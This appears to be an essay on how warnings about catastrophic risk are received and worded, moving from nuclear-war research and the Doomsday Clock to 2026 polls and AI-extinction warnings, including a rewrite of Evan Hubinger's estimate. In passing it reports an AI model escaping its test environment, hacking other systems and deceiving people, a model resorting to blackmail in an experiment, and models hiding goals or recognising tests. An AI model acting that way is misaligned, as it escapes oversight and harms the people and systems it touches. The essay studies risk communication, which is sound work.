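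Fiske compared the average American to a friend who had cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend rarely thought about it and didn't change her life. Some people called her brave, and others said she was in denial.

Fiske's review suggests less dramatic reasons for inaction. Most people do little about any political issue beyond voting. They also pictured nuclear war in the abstract, more as "utter destruction" than as particular people getting hurt. And they didn't expect their actions to make a difference, the same lack of efficacy that weakens fear appeals. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists placed more of the blame on campaigners, arguing that their frightening tactics had numbed many people (*Scared stiff*, 1986).

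Two small groups did act. Antinuclear activists campaigned because they thought people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one. Survivalists, who believed the reverse, built shelters and stored food. Both groups thought about nuclear war far more than most people did. Fiske concluded that making a danger more salient, as *The Day After* did for a few weeks, strengthens whatever response a person was already inclined to make. A warning can therefore produce both more activists and more survivalists.

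These studies mostly compared people at a single point in time, so they can't show that confidence made people activists. Someone who joins a campaign for other reasons may become more confident after meeting a senator.

### The Doomsday Clock

Since 1947 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used a clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe, represented by midnight. The first clock was set at seven minutes to midnight. Rabinowitch, the magazine's editor, decided when to move the hands until he died in 1973, and a board of experts has done so since. The board uses its judgment rather than a formula, and now also considers climate change and new technologies.

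It is unclear whether the Doomsday Clock affects public opinion. Each move makes the news, but the board that sets it moves the hands in response to events such as wars and arms treaties, which could change people's minds on their own. An experiment could describe the same events to two groups and show the clock to only one. Even if the clock alarms people, it gives them no remedy, so an activist and a survivalist could both feel vindicated when the hands move closer to midnight.

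### The Politico poll

A poll for Politico suggests that fear of AI is also compatible with more than one response. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September 2026, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

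In total, 63% saw a real possibility of destruction, but only 48% wanted to pause development, while 31% wanted it to continue. So at least 15% of adults saw at least a moderate risk but didn't choose a pause, though some may have been undecided. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were also split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries.

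Landymore (2026) concludes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Americans agree about the threat but not about the response. The figures support this only weakly, because the two candidates' voters differed on both. Harris voters were 10 percentage points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk and 14 points more likely to want a pause.

Other polls show less willingness to race. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters told Fox News they preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of 2,702 voters surveyed in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But "careful development" and "stricter rules" sound like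 smaller sacrifices than slowing down and falling behind. People may want both safety and the lead, and their answers may depend on how much of one they would have to give up for the other.

Republicans and older people care most about the United States leading the world in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought this was extremely or very important, as did 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. It also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead, while 12% thought the United States was.

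### Why the same warning can support restraint or a race

People who hear that AI is dangerously powerful may take its power as a reason to build it first. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each decide whether to pause AI development or keep building. If only one builds, it gains power worth 10 points and the other loses 10. Each country that builds also creates a risk of catastrophe, with an average loss of 4 points for each country. The table shows the results for country A.

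| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0 | −14 |
| A builds | +6 | −8 |

A is better off building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both build and end up at −8, although both would have been at 0 if they had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a warning convinces both governments that each builder adds 15 points of risk instead of 4. Each is then better off pausing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar argument, that growing fear of uncontrolled AI gives countries more room to cooperate. But if the warning also convinces them that AI is more powerful than they had thought, they expect to gain more from building it. If the original figures for power and risk both double, to 20 and 8 points, both countries still build, and each ends up at −16.

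The example assumes that a catastrophe would hurt both countries, whichever caused it. Many people may instead hear a warning about AI as a warning about the enemy's AI. That would have been reasonable with the atomic bomb, because Americans had much more to fear from Soviet bombs than from their own. It makes less sense if the danger is that nobody can control superintelligence, since an American system could be as deadly to Americans as a Chinese one. In the Quinnipiac poll, fear of human misuse was more common than fear of autonomous AI, and it fits more easily with wanting one's own country to win.

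The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with a tenth of a point more support on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that some people consider military AI dangerous but necessary.

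This correlation is small and doesn't show that warnings increase support for military AI. Contrary to another of the researchers' predictions, people with more confidence in international rules were also more supportive. Both unexpected results could occur because some people tend to pick high numbers. Belief in AI's benefits predicted support much more strongly than perceived risk did.

### Agreements and statements about human control

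An agreement could get both countries in the example to 0 if neither could gain by cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that this depends on whether each country would have time to respond if the other secretly resumed development. Computing power would keep growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a cheater could advance and the less time the other country would have to respond. Such an agreement would have to solve the inspection problem that defeated Baruch.

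China may not be racing towards superintelligence now, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the country may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. American politicians who warn of losing to China could therefore help push it into racing.

In the autumn of 2026, governments began to say that people must stay in control of AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, China said in its account of the meeting that both countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for all nations to agree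 that humans must always keep control, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

A government can support human control and still develop AI as fast as possible. Ortutay and Sanders reported that Trump has resisted a slowdown because he worries China would gain an advantage. Voters may be no keener on a joint approach. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while 49%, including 6 in 10 Republicans, wanted it to act independently.

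## How AI warnings should be worded, timed and delivered

People who issue warnings can avoid making the danger sound larger or smaller than the evidence suggests. They can also choose who delivers the warning, when to deliver it, and what action to recommend, though no wording can guarantee that people will respond as hoped.

### Two meanings of calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated when their probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it rains on about one in ten of the days for which a well-calibrated weather forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain. Calibration can also mean matching the strength of a warning's language to the evidence, so that writers use "could", "probably will" and "will" only where the evidence supports each one.

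A few hundred forecasts are enough to check a weather forecaster's probabilities. A forecast of human extinction is much harder to check, because nobody would be alive to score it if it came true, and survival would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose a listener has equal confidence in two experts, one who puts the risk of extinction by 2036 at 10% and one who puts it at 0.1%. If people are still alive in 2036, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence in the more worried expert only from 50% to about 47%, because both experts thought survival was likely. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, also points out that no field has a track record of predicting extinction from AI.

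Forecasts of nearer events can partly substitute for forecasts of distant ones. A researcher could publish 50 predictions for the coming year, such as the chance that a new model will hide a goal during a safety test. Anyone could then check how often the events she gave a 10% chance happened. Todd scored forecasts of AI capabilities in a similar way.

A good record on such questions wouldn't show that the researcher is right about extinction. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, notes that AI could gain dangerous abilities without anyone deploying it, without it defeating the safeguards, or without it killing everyone. Each step needs its own argument, and multiplying their guessed probabilities can mislead. If three steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 12.5% if they are independent, but could be as high as 50% if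 the same cause tends to produce them all.

Readers can check the language of a warning more easily, because they can compare each claim with the evidence for it today. Someone who says "AI could kill everyone" needs a plausible account of how that would happen, while someone who says "AI will kill everyone" needs far more.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, some participants read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

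Across the four experiments, ranges slightly lowered trust in the numbers (*d* = −0.15) and made almost no difference to trust in their source (−0.03). The vague sentence lowered trust more, by 0.55 in the numbers and 0.21 in the source. In an experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range did not detectably lower trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same when they tested Covid-19 statistics on 10,519 people.

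People's reactions to ranges vary more than these averages show. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, in a group of earlier studies, 25% to 49% of participants thought ranges made a source seem honest and competent, while 8% to 20% thought they made it seem dishonest and incompetent.

Most of these numbers described the present, but warnings are about the future. Howe and colleagues tested a prediction of sea level rise on 1,174 American adults (Stanford News, *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, 2019). Some read only that the sea would rise about 4 feet in a century. Others also read that it could rise as little as 1 foot or as much as 7, and the share of them with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher. But when the message added that storm surges could make the effects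 worse in unpredictable ways, the share was 4.9 points lower than among those who read only the 4-foot figure.

People seem to accept uncertainty more readily when it has limits. This is a problem for anyone who warns of extinction from AI, because nobody knows the limits. Inventing a narrow range could make the warning more persuasive, but it would be dishonest.

Admitting uncertainty can also protect trust later. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues showed 328 British adults an official's announcement about an imaginary Covid-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). In one version, the official confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and promised an end to restrictions. In the other, the official said it was between 50% and 70% effective, explained that the data allowed nothing more precise, and only hoped for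 an end to restrictions. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. When they learned that the true figure was nearer 40%, those who had read the confident version lost more trust (*d* = 0.34).

The true figure fell outside the range, so the cautious official was wrong too, but admitting uncertainty still helped. The range may not explain all of the benefit, because the confident official had also made a promise that now looked doubtful.

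Honesty can make a message less persuasive in the short run. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In an AI warning, the equivalent of a drawback is a fact that weakens the warning, such as current models posing little risk. Mentioning it may persuade fewer people now but leave more of them willing to listen to later warnings.

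### What people hear in "likely" and in "10%"

People differ widely in what they take "likely" to mean, as van der Bles and colleagues note from earlier research. Listeners supply their own probability from what they know about the subject and the speaker. A doctor who calls a side effect likely may mean a one-in-ten chance, because most side effects are much rarer, while a friend who says rain is likely probably means a chance of more than half. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, but many readers of a newspaper report won't know that.

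A number removes this ambiguity but can seem more rigorous than it is. Valentine's *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (2026) explains that AI researchers who speak of a 20% chance of extinction mean roughly that it is unlikely but far from impossible. Most other people know probabilities from rain forecasts, polls and surgical survival rates, so they assume that an expert calculated the figure by an established method. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the effect to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

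It is better to give a probability in an AI warning, and say that it is a judgment, than to leave the number out, as some critics would prefer. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number because the subject is too complicated to think through. But without a number, a warning that AI "could" kill everyone might mean a chance of 0.01% or of 90%, which call for very different responses.

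### Rewriting Evan Hubinger's warning

In September 2026 Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon's warning in a post on X. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He then put his personal estimate at ">10% within the next decade".

People soon confused Hubinger's estimate, which runs to 2036, with Coxon's own post. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which means about 2030. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's name and date. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but then described the estimate as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. The mistake matters because a 10% risk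 spread evenly over ten years would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030.

Hubinger had explained some of his reasons ten months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought that current models were mostly well aligned, but that alignment would get harder once models did work too complex for people to check. In early 2024 he had considered three ways in which training could produce a dangerous model, and estimated the chance that each would prove catastrophic:

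| Possible cause | Estimate in early 2024 | What he wrote in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict huge amounts of text makes a model dangerous by itself | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5%, because much larger models had not become dangerous this way |
| Later training accidentally rewards a model for acting like a harmful character | 10–15% | Has happened, but so far in forms that are easy to detect |
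| Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, rewards a model for seeking power | 20–25% | Still the greatest concern, and mostly untested because companies had done little such training |

These are not estimates of extinction within ten years, and the essay doesn't convert them into one. But they show readers what kind of judgment lies behind the figure. A fuller version of the warning could read:

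> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036. This is a personal judgment based on research into how AI models behave, since there are no past cases to count. Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low and is more worried about future systems that learn to pursue long-term goals and hide them. The estimate assumes that companies keep making AI more capable at about the current pace. Other experts' estimates range from almost zero to 99%, and the median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control within 100 years. Hubinger's estimate should rise if models trained on long tasks turn out to hide their goals, and fall if they don't. Governments should require companies to test for this before releasing a model and to let independent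 experts check the results.

Hubinger has not approved this text. The assumption about pace, the evidence that should change the estimate and the request to governments are all suggestions that he might reject.

Naming him and calling the estimate personal stops readers from mistaking it for Anthropic's official position or a scientific finding. The warning loses some authority, because "we" implied that the whole company agreed. Giving the year prevents the confusion with 2030, but it also gives critics a specific date to check the prediction against.

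Stating the basis for the figure lets readers judge how much weight to give it, and some will give it little. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that Hubinger called the current risk from today's models "low". Readers may take that as a reason to wait, but if a warning leaves it out, anyone who later learns it from a critic might feel misled.

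Stating the condition a forecast depends on makes clear that people can change the outcome. If companies slow down and nobody dies, the forecast won't have failed. But a forecaster can use almost any condition as an excuse, so the condition should be one that outsiders can check, such as how much computing power companies use to train their largest models.

The range is the addition with the greatest drawbacks, because people dislike disagreement between experts more than gaps in the data. It also gives extreme views more attention than they may deserve. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) attributes the 99% estimate to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the estimate near zero to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Giving a median helps, but the choice of average matters too. EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* gives both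 a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the 2023 survey. A warner could alarm people by quoting the mean, or calm them by quoting the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in a separate tournament.

Such numbers can also make experts seem more divided about what to do than they are. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he had invited. Of these, 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

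Saying what would change the estimate gives people something to watch for before any catastrophe. But Hubinger notes in his essay that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. A dangerous model might therefore pass the test, which would lower the estimate when it should have risen.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon's warning did not tell people what to do. The request to governments supplies an action, and messages that include a workable one tend to persuade better. But it also gives people who dislike the proposed law a reason to doubt the danger. Hubinger's own list of what needs doing is mostly research, such as finding ways to see what a model is thinking, which few readers can help with.

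The rewrite is also about seven times as long as the post, and headline writers will cut it. Hubinger could keep some control by supplying his own short version: "I put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2036 above 10%, mostly from systems that don't exist yet." This leaves out the range and the action, but it would be hard to confuse with Coxon's claim.

### Choices beyond the wording

The table grades the evidence for six recommendations. "Direct" means that researchers studied messages about AI. "Another field" means that they studied messages about something else, such as vaccines or weather. "Inference" means that nobody seems to have tested the recommendation itself.

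| Choice | Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Use experts with no party role and little to gain | Another field, with some direct |
| Nearby or extreme harm | Begin with a real incident that makes the extreme harm more plausible | Direct, but weak |
| Date or trigger | Name an observable event that should prompt action | Inference |
| One warning level or several | Separate current systems from future ones | Inference |
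| Repetition | Repeat the warning when the evidence changes | Inference |
| Follow-up | Compare the forecast with what happened | Another field |

The best direct evidence on the messenger comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. One script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

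This fits the evidence from Covid-19 that experts divide people less than politicians do, though the three men are company leaders, not neutral experts. A former employee may be a better choice. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026), which answers the charge that he wanted to raise the company's value.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Most participants had not heard of this attack on the company Hugging Face, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. The most convincing order was present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then the Hugging Face story, then the risk of catastrophe, and finally specific rules.

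This supports a recommendation to begin with nearby harm, but focus groups are small and have no comparison group. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the story may not explain the whole difference. Participants had supported the specific rules in July whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners might decide not to mention extinction at all. If extinction is their real reason for wanting the rules, hiding it would be a kind of deception, and people might resent it when they found out.

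A nearby harm should also be relevant to the extreme one. A model that escapes its test environment is some evidence that people could lose control of a more capable one. High electricity bills are a fair complaint about data centers, but they aren't evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

Naming a trigger means saying what should happen if a particular event occurs. For example, if independent testers find that a model deliberately hides its abilities, its maker should stop training larger models until it can explain why. Triggers avoid the trouble climate campaigners have had when their deadlines passed. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* similarly asks what findings would make Anthropic, which has a policy for managing risk, slow down, and who would check. But a trigger is useful only if the danger can be detected in time. Anyone issuing a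 warning who doubts this should say so and ask for precautions now. An estimate that covers a period, such as Hubinger's, should still include its date.

Several warning levels would let people express more than "safe" and "doomed". Hubinger's comments already contain two, a low risk from current models and a much higher one from future systems. In experiments with weather warnings and games, people made better decisions when they knew the odds. That is a reason to expect levels to help, although the experiments gave people probabilities, not levels. The levels must also measure the severity of the danger, which the WHO's 2009 alert stages did not. Each AI warning level should be tied to an action and to stated evidence requirements for raising or lowering the warning, so that officials can't keep it at the top level indefinitely.

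The evidence gives no ideal number of warnings, and Coxon's warning drew a huge audience despite all the earlier ones. Still, people have little reason to keep listening to someone who repeats the same sentence every month. It would be more useful to say what has changed since the last warning, including anything reassuring. There is still reason to keep warning people if the danger remains and many haven't heard of it.

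When nothing happens after a warning, the warner should say what the forecast was, what happened, and whether the estimate has changed. Batteux and colleagues describe earlier studies of how people judge forecasters after the event. People who learned of an imaginary terrorist attack found forecasters more credible, and blamed them less, if the forecasters had expressed uncertainty. Investors trusted forecasters less after a wrong prediction if the forecasters had not acknowledged uncertainty. But there was no sign of a difference for geological forecasts. These studies concern what forecasters said beforehand, so they don't show whether an explanation afterwards restores trust.

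Hubinger set a good example for follow-ups when he lowered one estimate from 5–10% to 1–5%. He gave the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. But he published the revision in a technical essay that few people outside the field will have read.

### The case against softening

This advice to qualify and explain warnings could tempt experts to understate a danger. An expert who believes the risk is 10% may tell journalists 2% to avoid seeming hysterical. That is as badly calibrated as saying 50%, and by the cost-loss rule, it could also lead people to skip a worthwhile precaution.

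Scientists may be more likely to understate risks than to exaggerate them. In 2013 Brysse and colleagues found that past climate projections had tended to underestimate changes. They suggested that scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism make researchers reluctant to report dramatic results. AI researchers may differ, since some gain fame or funding from alarming predictions. But those who fear ridicule, or want to keep a job at an AI company, have reasons to understate their concerns.

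Understatement can also damage trust if the danger turns out to be real. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about Covid-19 made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt that key information had been missing, including on harms and uncertainty. The respondents were looking back and already had doubts, so they may have blamed what they were told for opinions they would have held anyway. But their complaint is consistent with experiments by Petersen and colleagues, in which vague reassurance lowered trust.

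The reaction to Hubinger's post may be another example. Similar estimates had been public for years, but Axios attributed the panic to millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Some of those people might have been less shocked and less suspicious if companies had told them plainly about these discussions much earlier.

Balancing a warning, unlike softening it, adds facts without playing down the danger. In April 2021, British researchers compared messages that urged people to take a Covid-19 vaccine with messages that set out its benefits, risks and uncertainties. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people found the balanced messages no less trustworthy, and people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy.

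Sometimes the accurate version of a warning will persuade fewer people. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on an experiment in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. The researcher said the experiment was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A vivid example is acceptable if the audience also learns that researchers invented the situation to see what the model would do. Leaving that out would make the story more frightening, but it would give policymakers a false belief about how AI behaves in ordinary use.
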